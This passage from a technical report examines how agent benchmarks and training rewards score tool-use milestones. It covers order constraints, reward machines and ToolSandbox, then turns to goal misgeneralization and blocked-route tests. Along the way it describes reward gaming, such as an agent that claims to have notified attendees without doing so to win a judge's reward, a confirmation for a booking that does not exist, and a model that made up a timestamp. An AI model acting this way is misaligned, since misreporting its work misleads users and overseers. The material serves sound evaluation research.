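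In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) are more open to checking the agent's path. For a simple task with one best solution, they recommend strictly checking that the agent reached a specific milestone, such as running the tests. For a complex task, where the agent may take an unexpected but correct path, they advise against requiring a fixed tool sequence and suggest judging the outcome, for example with a language model. Anthropic cautions that such judges cost more than code-based checks, give varying answers, and need calibration against human experts.

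Mullen and Gunderman illustrate the strict kind of check with a question about the weather in Mountain View, California. The test fails unless the agent calls the web search tool. An action-based check makes sense here, because a lookup leaves no trace in the environment and a plausible guess might be right. But an agent that also had a weather service could get a current and accurate answer without searching the web, and it would fail the test. A test that accepted a call to any tool that returns live weather would pass this agent and still catch one that guessed.

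## Milestones in a fixed order, a partial order or no order

A designer who drops a fixed tool sequence still has to decide how much of the order to keep. A recording lists its steps in one order, but usually only part of that order matters. For example, an agent should not confirm a flight before booking it, but it can book the hotel before or after the flight.

Suppose an agent has to arrange a business trip, and a designer takes five milestones from a recording:

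1. flight search opened
2. flight booked
3. flight confirmation sent to the traveller
4. hotel booked
5. hotel address added to the traveller's calendar

The five milestones, three for the flight and two for the hotel, can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 sequences. A fixed order allows one of them. A partial order requires some milestones to come before others and leaves the rest of the ordering free. Here the designer might keep the flight milestones in their listed order and the hotel milestones in theirs, with no constraint between the two chains. The sequence then depends only on which two of the five positions the hotel milestones take, so 10 sequences are allowed. With no order, all 120 are allowed.

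### Five runs under three rules

The table shows the scores for five runs. The fixed order uses Zheng and colleagues' pointer, which marks the next milestone on the list, and only that milestone can count. Under the partial order, a milestone counts only if every milestone that must precede it has already occurred. Each milestone occurs at most once, and the software checks for it only when it occurs.

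| Run | Fixed order | Partial order | No order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the recording | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Arranges the hotel first, then the flight | 3/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Books the flight without opening the search | 0/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| Never books the flight, but sends the confirmation | 1/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| Sends the confirmation, then books the flight | 2/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The hotel-first run loses credit for two milestones under the fixed order, for no good reason. This happens partly because the software checks each milestone only once. If it rechecked the bookings after the flight confirmation, it would find the hotel reserved and the address in the calendar, and the run would get full credit.

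Unordered counting fails on the last two runs. In one, the agent sends the traveller a confirmation for a flight that doesn't exist, which earns a fifth of full credit. In the other, the agent announces a booking before making it, when it could still fall through, and earns full credit.

The partial order handles both of these better, but it scores the run that books without searching too low. That run is valid if the agent already knows the flight number, yet it scores below the run that never books a flight. It skips "Flight search opened", a route-specific milestone, and the order constraint then also cancels the credit for the booking and the confirmation, so the run loses three milestones instead of one.

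The designer can fix the ranking by no longer requiring the search to come first, which leaves 30 acceptable sequences. The run without a search then earns 4/5, and the run without a flight still earns 3/5. An ordering constraint is useful only where the later milestone would be impossible or harmful without the earlier one, and the designer can't tell from a single recording which constraints meet that condition.

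### Checkpoints along a video

In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) used a looser version of the fixed order for three Atari games in which an agent acting at random almost never scores. They placed a checkpoint every 16 frames, or about once a second, in a YouTube video of a person playing each game. The agent earned a reward of 0.5 whenever a neural network rated its screen as similar enough to a checkpoint. They had trained the network to match scenes across recordings with different colours and sizes.

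The checkpoints were in "soft order", so the agent could collect either the next checkpoint or the one after it. On the trip, this rule would give 4/5 to the run that books without searching. It would also give credit for a confirmation sent straight after the search. A run that missed two milestones in a row would earn nothing after them. Soft order allows small gaps in the recorded route, but not a different arrangement of it. The hotel-first run would still get only 3/5, because the hotel milestones are too far down the list when the agent reaches them.

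The checkpoint reward worked well in these games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent averaged 37,233 points with that reward alone, while an average human player scored 4,743. With the game's own points added to the reward, the agent averaged 58,175. Without checkpoints, the same learner collected none of the game's rare rewards. Agents trained on three different videos all cleared the first level, but one video led to a higher score than the other two.

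*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) trained an agent to maximize the game score directly and did not reward it for resembling the demonstrator, which makes a flawed demonstration less of a problem. *Go-Explore* (2019) points out that this approach also gives the agent a reason to remove wasted steps from the demonstration when later points are worth less than earlier ones. With closely spaced checkpoints, the agent can instead lose reward by taking a shortcut, because it misses the checkpoints along the way.

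### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that tracks which stages of a task are done and assigns a reward to each move between stages. The designer supplies a function that translates situations in the environment into events such as "has wood", and each event can move the machine to another stage. The agent's input includes the current stage as well as its ordinary observation, so it can learn to behave differently before and after collecting the wood.

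Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, studied what happens when a reward machine contains only one way of doing a task. They used CraftWorld, a grid game based on Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes things from them. The agent can build an iron bridge by taking wood and iron to a factory, or a rope bridge by taking wood and grass to a toolshed.

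| Machine built from | Sequences it contains |
|---|---|
| One sequence | wood, iron, factory |
| One partial-order plan | wood, iron, factory; iron, wood, factory |
| All partial-order plans | both of the above; wood, grass, toolshed; grass, wood, toolshed |

A partial-order plan for the iron bridge lets the agent collect iron before wood, but it still requires an iron bridge. If the iron is on the far side of the map, the agent has to go there even when the grass is nearby. Only the third machine, which Varricchione and colleagues call maximally permissive, lets the agent choose between the bridges.

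The machine gives −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. It gives no bonus for reaching a stage, so an agent gains nothing by gathering materials and then stopping. The agent gets the highest total reward by taking the shortest permitted route.

### Generating every plan from a model

To build the permissive machine, a person writes a planning model that lists each abstract action in the game, what it requires and what it changes. An algorithm then works backwards from the goal. It starts with "has bridge" as an unmet condition and finds two actions that produce a bridge, using the factory and using the toolshed. If it picks the factory, it now needs wood and iron, so it adds the actions that supply them.

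The algorithm puts one action before another only if the first supplies something the second needs, or if the wrong order would undo something a later step needs. Once it has a complete plan, it goes back and looks for another that uses the toolshed. In the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions in the model, although Varricchione and colleagues expect most models to be small enough for this not to matter.

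They prove a ranking of the best policies that an agent can learn with each machine:

value with all plans ≥ value with one partial-order plan ≥ value with one sequence

The inequalities hold because adding options can't make the best option worse. Any policy available under a sequence is also available under a partial-order plan that allows that sequence, and any policy available under that plan is also available when the machine contains every plan. The second inequality requires the partial-order plan to allow the sequence. Where iron is scarce, for example, a single sequence for the rope bridge could easily beat a partial-order plan for the iron bridge.

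A second theorem gives a condition under which the permissive machine leads to the fewest possible steps. The planning model must be able to express the goal, and a quickest way to reach it must pass through the stages of some plan in the model, in an order the plan allows. In practice, the model must include every method that could be quickest from some starting position.

If the model leaves out grass, "all plans" includes every plan for an iron bridge but none that uses grass. Similarly, if a model for moving a meeting described only the calendar and mail apps, it would generate every workable order of using them but not the scripted calendar command. The permissive machine therefore depends on what the person who wrote the model thought to include, though not on a recording.

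### What the permissive machine gained and cost

Varricchione and colleagues tested the machines on three tasks: building a bridge, collecting gold by using a bridge, and collecting either gold or a gem, which requires an axe. The first two tasks each have two partial-order plans and four sequences, and the third has three partial-order plans and seven sequences. For each task, they made ten maps of 41 by 41 cells, designed so that the best plan depends on where the agent starts. Each agent trained for 10 million steps.

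On all three tasks, agents with the permissive machine did best, followed by agents with one partial-order plan and then agents with one sequence. The single-plan results pool agents trained on every available plan, including plans that suited the map poorly. The comparison therefore shows how much worse agents do when they commit to a plan without knowing which is best, and doesn't show that the permissive machine beats the best single plan.

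Results from one map of the gold-or-gem task illustrate this.

| Machine | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| All plans | 60 |
| Gem plan only | 60 |
| Gold by rope bridge only | 63 |
| Gold by iron bridge only | did not finish |

The permissive machine would not have helped a designer who knew to choose the gem plan for this map and starting position, but if the designer had chosen the iron bridge, the agent still could not have completed the task after 10 million training steps.

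The permissive agent learned more slowly on all three tasks, especially on gold-or-gem. Varricchione and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between how good the final policy is and how much experience the agent needs to learn it. The machine's size may be part of the reason. Their construction gives the permissive machine for the bridge task nine stages, compared with four for a single sequence, and the learning algorithm has to estimate the value of actions separately in each stage.

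They recommend the permissive machine when the quality of the final policy matters most, and suggest that a varied sample of plans might be a workable compromise. The drawback could be greater for language-model agents, because running a large model for dozens of steps takes far more computation than moving through a grid.

### A graph of milestones and a list of forbidden events

Designers can also write the order constraints by hand, as Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, did for a benchmark from Apple. It has 1,032 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for messages, contacts, reminders and settings to help a simulated user. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message but cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

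1. Cellular service is on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent has called the message tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The database contains the right message to the right number, after milestone 3.

This graph allows two of the 24 possible sequences. The software scores how similar each milestone is to each turn of the conversation, from 0 to 1. Among the assignments of milestones to turns that follow the graph's order, it then looks for the one with the highest average score. If the agent tries to send the message, gets an error, turns on cellular service and tries again, it can still get full credit, because the software matches milestone 3 to the second attempt.

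The same tolerance would apply to a premature confirmation in the trip example. If the agent sent one confirmation before booking the flight and another afterwards, the software would match the second and give full credit, because the order constraint withholds credit for the first message but doesn't penalize it.

ToolSandbox scenarios can also define "minefields", events that must not happen, and a run that triggers one scores zero overall. In one scenario, the task depends on the current time but the agent has no tool for finding it. GPT-4 made up a timestamp and passed it to another tool, so it scored zero. For the trip, the designer could forbid sending a confirmation while no booking exists. This would catch both faulty runs in the table without restricting the order of any other steps.

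Forbidden events can't replace milestones, because an agent can avoid them all by doing nothing. ToolSandbox uses them mainly for tasks that the agent cannot complete. Mistral 7B scored 76.8 on those tasks and 29.8 overall, while GPT-4o scored 42.0 and 73.0. Lu and colleagues describe the high scores of some weak models on these tasks as a side effect of rarely calling tools correctly.

When one step depends on another, the environment may enforce the order, so the grader doesn't have to. In scenarios where a tool works only after the agent has changed a setting, GPT-4 scored 69.2 and Claude 3 Opus 74.5, while the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6 and Claude 3 Sonnet 84.5. The stronger models tended to issue dependent calls at the same time, such as turning on cellular service and sending the message, and the environment makes such combinations fail.

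Some milestones in the graph could still be specific to one route. If the user could supply the phone number, an agent that asked for it would never search the contacts and would score at most 3/4. Lu and colleagues reduce this risk by giving each subject area a single search tool that covers every field, which leaves few other ways to look something up, whereas an agent on an ordinary computer would have many more.

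Writing the graphs also takes a lot of work. One expert wrote the scenarios, another attempted them in the role of the agent, and at least four rounds of tests with models followed. Lu and colleagues say the benchmark is hard to enlarge because milestones, especially compulsory intermediate ones, require deep knowledge of the tools and many revisions.

### Exact, in-order and any-order matching

Developers can choose how strictly to treat order with ready-made software. Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators*, part of a library for testing agents, compares the names of the tools an agent called with an expected list. It has three modes. "Exact" gives 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 otherwise. The other two combine two fractions:

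precision = matching calls ÷ calls the agent made

recall = matching calls ÷ expected calls

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The "any order" mode counts every call that appears in both lists as a match. The default "in order" mode counts only the longest series of calls that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the expected calls are a, b, c and the agent calls a, x, b, the matching series is a, b, so precision, recall and the score are all 2/3.

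If each milestone in the trip corresponds to one tool call, the five runs score as follows.

| Run | Exact | In order | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the recording | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arranges the hotel first, then the flight | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Books the flight without opening the search | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Never books the flight, but sends the confirmation | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Sends the confirmation, then books the flight | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |

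In-order matching penalizes a skipped step much less than the pointer does. A run that skips the second milestone scores 0.89 with in-order matching and 1/5 with the pointer. But in-order matching scores the harmless hotel-first run below the run that sends a premature confirmation, because it treats every change in order as an error and counts moving two calls as a larger change than moving one. None of the three modes can express that the confirmation must follow the booking while the hotel step can come at any time.

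Both graded modes also penalize extra calls. A run that makes all five expected calls and five harmless lookups has a precision of 0.5 and scores 0.67. A separate check in the same library ignores order and has an option to permit extra calls. Developers could combine it with a short in-order check on the flight steps alone, but the in-order check would count the hotel calls as extras and lower the score.

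### Training rewards that ignore order

Several recent training methods score an agent's tool calls against recorded calls without regard to order. *ToolRL* (2025) compares tool names, parameter names and parameter values, and pairs the agent's calls with the recorded ones in the way that gives the highest total. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MatchTIR*, use a similar comparison but give each turn its own reward. For a recorded call with *k* parameters, a call to the same tool scores

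similarity = (1 + overlap in parameter names + number of correct values) ÷ (2 + *k*)

and a call to any other tool scores 0. The overlap is between 0 and 1. The algorithm then pairs calls one to one to maximize the total similarity, so an agent can't earn credit twice by repeating a call.

Suppose the recorded call books a flight and has two parameters, the flight number and the date. If the agent gives the right flight number but the wrong date, its call scores (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75. If it makes the correct booking through a different tool, its call scores 0.

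The method adds these scores to a reward of up to 1 for the final answer, so a failed run can again outscore a successful one. With five recorded calls, one per turn, a run that makes all of them but answers wrongly can score 5. A run that finds the right answer with a single unrecorded tool scores 1, or less if the designer penalizes unmatched calls.

*MatchTIR* improved results on three tool-use benchmarks. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 36.1, compared with 31.3 after training on outcome reward, and an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 39.9, compared with 34.9. But order-free matching probably didn't cause these gains. In the same tests, the better of two versions of ToolRL, which also ignores order, beat outcome reward by only about half a point on average. Qu, Dai and colleagues attribute their gains to crediting turns separately, and their main comparison doesn't include an ordered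 version of their reward.

*HiDiffTIR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the order-free matching but gives more weight to recorded calls that few runs in the group match, on the theory that these are harder. The weight is 1 minus the call's average score across the group. On ToolHop, a test of questions that require several tools, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 50.0, compared with 42.6 for *MatchTIR*. The *MatchTIR* figures are identical to those in its original paper, so the two methods may not have been tested side by side.

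That weighting could make a route-specific call more influential. Suppose seven of eight runs skip a recorded lookup because they don't need it, and one run makes it perfectly. The average score for the lookup is 1/8, so its weight is 7/8. A call that all eight runs make perfectly has a weight of 0. The formula gives a call with a low average score a high weight, whether the call is difficult or unnecessary.

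### Does the order rule affect training?

*MENTOR* (2025) directly compares ordered and unordered matching. It trains small language models to use tools by rewarding them for runs that resemble those of a larger teacher model. The experiment tests five flexible rewards, which differ in whether order matters, whether repeated calls count and whether partial matches earn credit. It also tests strict matching of the teacher's run and a reward for the outcome alone.

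The five flexible rewards produced nearly the same results. Models trained with any of them made fewer invalid tool calls than with strict matching and kept using tools often, whereas the model trained on outcomes alone tended to avoid tools. Preserving the teacher's order made little visible difference. *MENTOR* still adopts unordered matching, because an ordered reward can penalize a valid run that uses the same tools in a different order.

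These measures describe how the models used tools during training, not how many tasks they solved. The result may also depend on the tasks, because if each tool needs the previous tool's output, the agent can't change the order and an order rule has no effect. Ordered and unordered rewards should differ most on tasks like the trip, where some steps are independent and others can be done too early.

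A partial order suits such tasks, and *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses one in training. Its reward credits a recorded step only if the agent made a matching call after the steps it depends on. This alone would encourage an agent to make many calls so that some of them match, so a separate term penalizes calls beyond a set allowance. For the trip, that reward could withhold credit for the early confirmation and still give the hotel-first run full credit, provided the listed dependencies were right.

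*TIER* checks the individual steps of tool use, so that any valid path can earn credit. It reports accuracy above 90% at every task length from one to six steps, while agents trained with rewards tied to a reference path did badly on tasks of more than four steps. This suggests that longer tasks benefit from not tying the agent to the reference path. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because *TIER* also gives credit to runs that use different steps.

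## Copying the annotated steps without their purpose

An agent can take every annotated step in the right order without learning what the steps are for. For example, it might email the attendees after the calendar has already notified them. Imitating recorded steps and training with milestone rewards can both teach this habit, but for different reasons.

### Two ways to learn a step without its purpose

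In supervised training on demonstrations, also called imitation learning, developers give the model each situation in a recording and adjust it to make the recorded action more likely. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, write the quantity that this training minimizes as

loss = −Σ log π(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*)

Here *sᵢ* is a recorded situation, *aᵢ* is the action the person took in it, and π is the probability the model assigns to that action. A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the model assigns it 50%, and 0.11 if it assigns 90%. The loss doesn't depend on what the action achieved, so at a given probability, a step that changed the meeting's time adds the same amount as one that opened the wrong menu by accident. The model also gets no information about what a different action would have done.

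With milestone rewards, the agent chooses its own actions and sees the results, but it earns credit for anything that passes a milestone's check, such as opening the mail app without writing to anyone. Rewards for matching recorded actions have the same weakness at every step.

A check that relies on the agent's own account is weaker still. Suppose a language model judges whether the attendees have been told by reading only the agent's closing message. An agent that claims to have told them gets 0.2 whether or not it did. If sending the notices takes five steps and each step reduces the reward by 0.02, the agent gets 0.1 more by making the claim without sending anything, unless a separate outcome check catches it. Zheng and colleagues' text-similarity matching could fail in the same way if the agent itself wrote the descriptions being compared.

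Gao and colleagues' step scorer, which gave credit for the word "nothing", is a related case, although that text included no claim of completed work. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests tool use in a simulated retail business, guards against unsupported answers by keeping its own record of the information each successful tool call returns and checking that the final answer comes from a valid tool result.

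### Why success in training doesn't settle the question

If the annotated route always leads to the goal during training, an agent that follows the route and an agent that pursues the goal do the same things and earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem that two versions of a model can score equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere, and the scores don't determine which version training produces. The paper calls it goal misgeneralization when a model remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

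Their appendix gives a small example without a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then looks for weights that explain her choices. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant settles on 1, −5 and 2, which would mean she likes expensive flights and flying at night.

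| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First booking, chosen | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First booking, rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First booking, rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second booking, chosen | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second booking, rejected | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second booking, rejected | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

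Both sets of weights rank the chosen flight first in every past booking. Suppose Alice can now choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime one that costs 5 and a night one that costs 9. Her weights score them −5 and −12, so she would take the daytime flight. The assistant's weights score them 5 and 11, so it books the night flight. More past bookings of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake, because in those bookings the non-stop flight always left at night.

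### Changing the task

A researcher can tell the two kinds of agent apart by blocking or altering the annotated route, keeping the goal reachable, and measuring how much the success rate falls. The meeting task could use the following conditions.

| Condition | An agent that learned the goal | An agent that learned the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | moves the meeting | moves the meeting |
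| The event page won't open, but the calendar command works | uses the command | keeps trying to open the page |
| The calendar sends the notices itself | stops after saving | emails everyone again |
| The user asks for the calendar command by name | uses the command | uses the command, if it can |

The last condition is a control, because an agent that can't use the command at all would fail in the second condition even if it had learned the goal. Shah and colleagues require evidence that the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting before they call a failure goal misgeneralization.

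The best-known experiments of this kind used game-playing agents, not language models. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They also made the end wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

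The success rate alone can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained with the coin at the end still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward with the coin invisible. A blocked-route test therefore needs a baseline for how often an agent reaches the goal by accident.

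In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. An agent can thus learn to pursue an intermediate step even when only the outcome is rewarded, and a milestone reward for each key would presumably make this more likely.

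### Following a partner in the wrong order

Shah and colleagues' example with coloured spheres is closer to milestone reward. An agent had to visit several spheres in an order that changed between runs. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order sometimes led the way, then dropped out partway through, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the sequence.

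In the test, the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The trained agent still followed it and scored far below an agent moving at random. The trained agent's observations included the reward it had just received, so it had the information it needed to abandon the partner. Developers had not rewarded it for following, although they had trained it to predict where the partner was.

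Each sphere was in effect a milestone whose reward depended on the order of visits, and the milestones were correct, since the whole task was to visit the spheres in order. The agent still learned to copy a route, because following its partner always earned the rewards in training.

More varied training can help in such cases. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in a new level.

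Varying the training tasks may help less when milestones are route-specific. When the coin moved, the reward moved with it, so running to the end no longer earned the reward. But opening the mail app earns the "mail app opened" reward in every task where the app is available, even when nobody needs an email. Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, in which the feedback is correct but consistent with several goals, from cases where the reward itself is wrong. A route-specific milestone is a wrong reward. Adding tasks without the mail app would let the agent practice the alternative route, but it would still earn reward for opening the app in other tasks.

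### A language model that asks for the value of 6

Shah and colleagues also found a language model copying a step that had lost its purpose. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt with ten worked examples. In each example, the computer asked the user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6. The instructions were to answer once the computer knew the value of every variable.

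Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user told it what 6 was. It had picked up from the examples that a question comes before an answer, and no example showed a case where no question was needed. This is the same mistake as the second email to the attendees. Gopher's mistake came from examples in a prompt, with no reward or further training, so it is evidence about imitation in general.

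### Demonstrations compared with reinforcement learning

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations with reinforcement learning (RL) based on outcomes. They tested both methods on two tasks, using an 11-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. In a navigation task, it followed written directions through city streets.

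After training, the researchers changed one rule in each task. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings had all counted as 10 but now counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the commands changed from compass directions, such as "northeast", to turns, such as "slightly right". The prompt stated the new rule each time. Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some supervised training, and used the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the changed rules.

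| Task | Starting model | After more demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

More training on demonstrations made the model worse under the new rule every time. The most striking fall, from 80.8% to 1.3%, may partly reflect a narrow habit of writing compass directions. A model could produce the right route and still fail every step because it answered "northeast".

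Reinforcement learning didn't fully solve the problem either, and its gains in the card game were only 3 to 3.5 points. Chu and colleagues let the model revise its answers after feedback from a checker, and in the text version of the card game the gain fell from 5.99 points with ten attempts to 0.48 with one. When they started from a model that had trained too long on demonstrations, reinforcement learning couldn't restore its performance under the new rule. When they used no demonstrations, the model failed to improve because it didn't answer in a usable form. Many agents are also trained first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, so they may already have a habit of copying before milestone rewards begin.

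The choice of demonstrations could also explain part of the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) treats the difference as an effect of the training data and tries to narrow it by filtering the examples. It also notes that, in fairly small models, training on a stronger model's solutions can outperform reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

### What imitation carries over to new conditions

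Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained agents on demonstrations, then tested them in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. They used the standard unfamiliar tasks for ALFWorld, the household simulation. For the Berkeley function-calling test, the unfamiliar conversations lacked a function or value the agent needed, or contained much more text.

| Task and model | Familiar, before and after imitation | Unfamiliar, before and after imitation |
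|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama 8B | 25.0% → 80.5% | 18.8% → 63.3% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen 7B | 14.8% → 78.1% | 4.7% → 64.1% |
| Function calling, Llama 8B | 6.7% → 16.0% | 6.2% → 6.7% |
| Function calling, Qwen 7B | 10.6% → 26.7% | 7.1% → 7.6% |

In ALFWorld, most of the gain from imitation carried over, so the agents had learned more than a fixed list of steps. In function calling, Qwen gained 16.1 points on familiar conversations and only half a point on unfamiliar ones. It may have learned to make the expected call without learning when a call is possible. But the unfamiliar conversations are also harder, and Liu and Han found that the official scorer skips the turn in which the agent should ask for what is missing.

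Zhang, Chen and colleagues then tried to teach agents what their actions do. At each step of a demonstration, the agent proposed several other actions, and the software carried them out and recorded what happened. In one method, the agent learned to predict these results before it trained on the demonstrations. In the other, it explained in writing why the demonstrated action was better, for example because the $30 shirt exceeded the customer's $20 budget, and trained on the explanation together with the action.

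On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, Llama 8B's success rate rose from 63.3% with plain imitation to 78.1% with the first method and 72.7% with the second. Function calling improved by 0.7 to 8.5 points across three models. Explanations helped only when they drew on observed results. When the model wrote reasons for the recorded actions without trying any others, its success rate fell from 80.5% to 74.2% on familiar ALFWorld tasks and from 47.3% to 25.0% in an online store.

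The second method still assumes that the recorded action is the best one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that when many actions are proposed, some of the others would also have led to success. The agent then learns a reason for rejecting a valid alternative. Predicting results avoids this because the model learns what each action does without being told which one was right.

### Blocking a route for language-model agents

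Several recent benchmarks block a route on purpose. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) has 830 questions that an agent answers by calling functions from a library of 4,450. Each question has at least two solutions that share no functions. The software disables the first function the agent calls towards a solution and tells the agent to try a different one. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1%, and GPT-4o's from 60.5% to 38.4%. The accuracy of three open models fell by similar proportions.

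The functions were new to these models, so they had no annotated route to copy, and the fall doesn't show that they were attached to one. In 53–66% of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 12–26%, it appeared but the agent didn't use it. The agent may have persisted with a failed plan or not recognized a good one. When Qwen 2.5 was given only the three relevant functions and didn't need to search, blocking one made little difference.

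*PlanBench-XL* also shows how much the fall depends on the remaining route. GPT-5.4 answered 51.90% of the retail questions when nothing was blocked, around 30% when one workable route remained, and 11.36% when that route was the longest available. Liu and colleagues also found agents especially vulnerable when a blocked tool gave no error message. In one example, a tool that should report the status of a refund returns "tuna". An agent may fail here because it doesn't notice the problem and so never considers changing route.

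A test must also guarantee that another route exists. When *CostBench* (2025) removes tools in the middle of a task, it keeps those that perform single steps, so the agent can still reach the goal by a longer sequence. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates three situations: those where retrying the same tool can work, those where only a different tool can work, and those where nothing can work and the agent should hand the problem over. An agent that always retries would do well in the first and fail in the other two. Reinforcement learning in *Bench2Robust* also made an agent over 6 percentage points more robust than the model it started from.

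### Isolating the effect of milestones

None of these experiments isolates the effect of milestones taken from an annotated route. CoinRun and the game with keys used outcome reward. In the spheres experiment, the agent earned reward for each sphere, but visiting the spheres was the task itself. Gopher's question and the results after demonstration training concern imitation. The performance drops on blocked routes in *Hell or High Water* and *PlanBench-XL* measure how well existing models replan.

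A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same number of runs, and change only the reward. The first copy would get outcome reward. The second would also get credit for milestones from the annotated route. The third would get the same amount of extra credit, but for milestones that every valid route passes. This would separate the effect of following one route from that of partial credit in general. A fourth copy could train on demonstrations alone. Both the annotated route and an alternative would have to work throughout training. The starting model should have seen few demonstrations of either, because Chu and colleagues could not rescue an overtrained model.

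The researcher would then block the annotated route and compare the falls:

extra dependence on the route = fall with annotated milestones − fall with outcome reward

Suppose the copy with annotated milestones drops from 90% to 40%, and the copy with outcome reward drops from 85% to 70%. The drops are 50 and 15 points, so the milestones add 35 points of dependence. If both copies can use the alternative when the user asks for it by name, lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drops. A similar drop in the third copy would suggest that the cause is partial credit in general rather than the annotated route.

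The same design could measure the effect of giving agents credit for steps they only claim to have taken. Two copies of the agent would train on identical milestones, one rewarded according to a database check and the other by a judge that reads only the agent's messages. The researcher would count how often each copy reports a step that the database shows it never took.

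## Finding milestones that every valid route passes

To tell whether annotated milestones tie an agent to one route, a researcher needs to compare them with milestones that every valid route passes. Researchers in classical planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions from an explicit model of what each action requires and changes, call such milestones landmarks. A landmark is a fact that must hold at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia studied landmarks and ways of finding them in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2004).

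### Removing a fact and looking for another way

To find the landmarks of the meeting task, a designer first lists the actions an agent could take.

| Action | Requires | Makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar app | nothing | calendar app opened |
| Open the event's page | calendar app opened | event page opened |
| Change the time and save | event page opened | event set for Thursday 15:00 |
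| Open the mail app | nothing | mail app opened |
| Write to the attendees | mail app opened | attendees notified |
| Issue the calendar command | nothing | event set for Thursday 15:00; attendees notified |

To test whether a fact is a landmark, the designer deletes every action that makes it true and checks whether the remaining actions can still reach the goal. Without the action that opens the mail app, the calendar command still moves the meeting and tells everyone, so "mail app opened" is not a landmark. "Calendar app opened" and "event page opened" fail the test for the same reason. But if the designer deletes both actions that set the event for Thursday 15:00, nothing else can move the meeting, so the event being set for that time is a landmark, as is "attendees notified".

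The result depends on the list of actions. If the user's employer forbids scripted access, the last row disappears and all five facts become landmarks. The test would give the same result if the designer forgot to list the command, but the result would then be wrong. Reward machines built from all partial-order plans also depend on a complete model.

Running the test exactly is hard because a program has to rule out every plan that avoids the fact. A model with 30 facts that can each be true or false has over a billion possible states. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. No known method is fast in every case.

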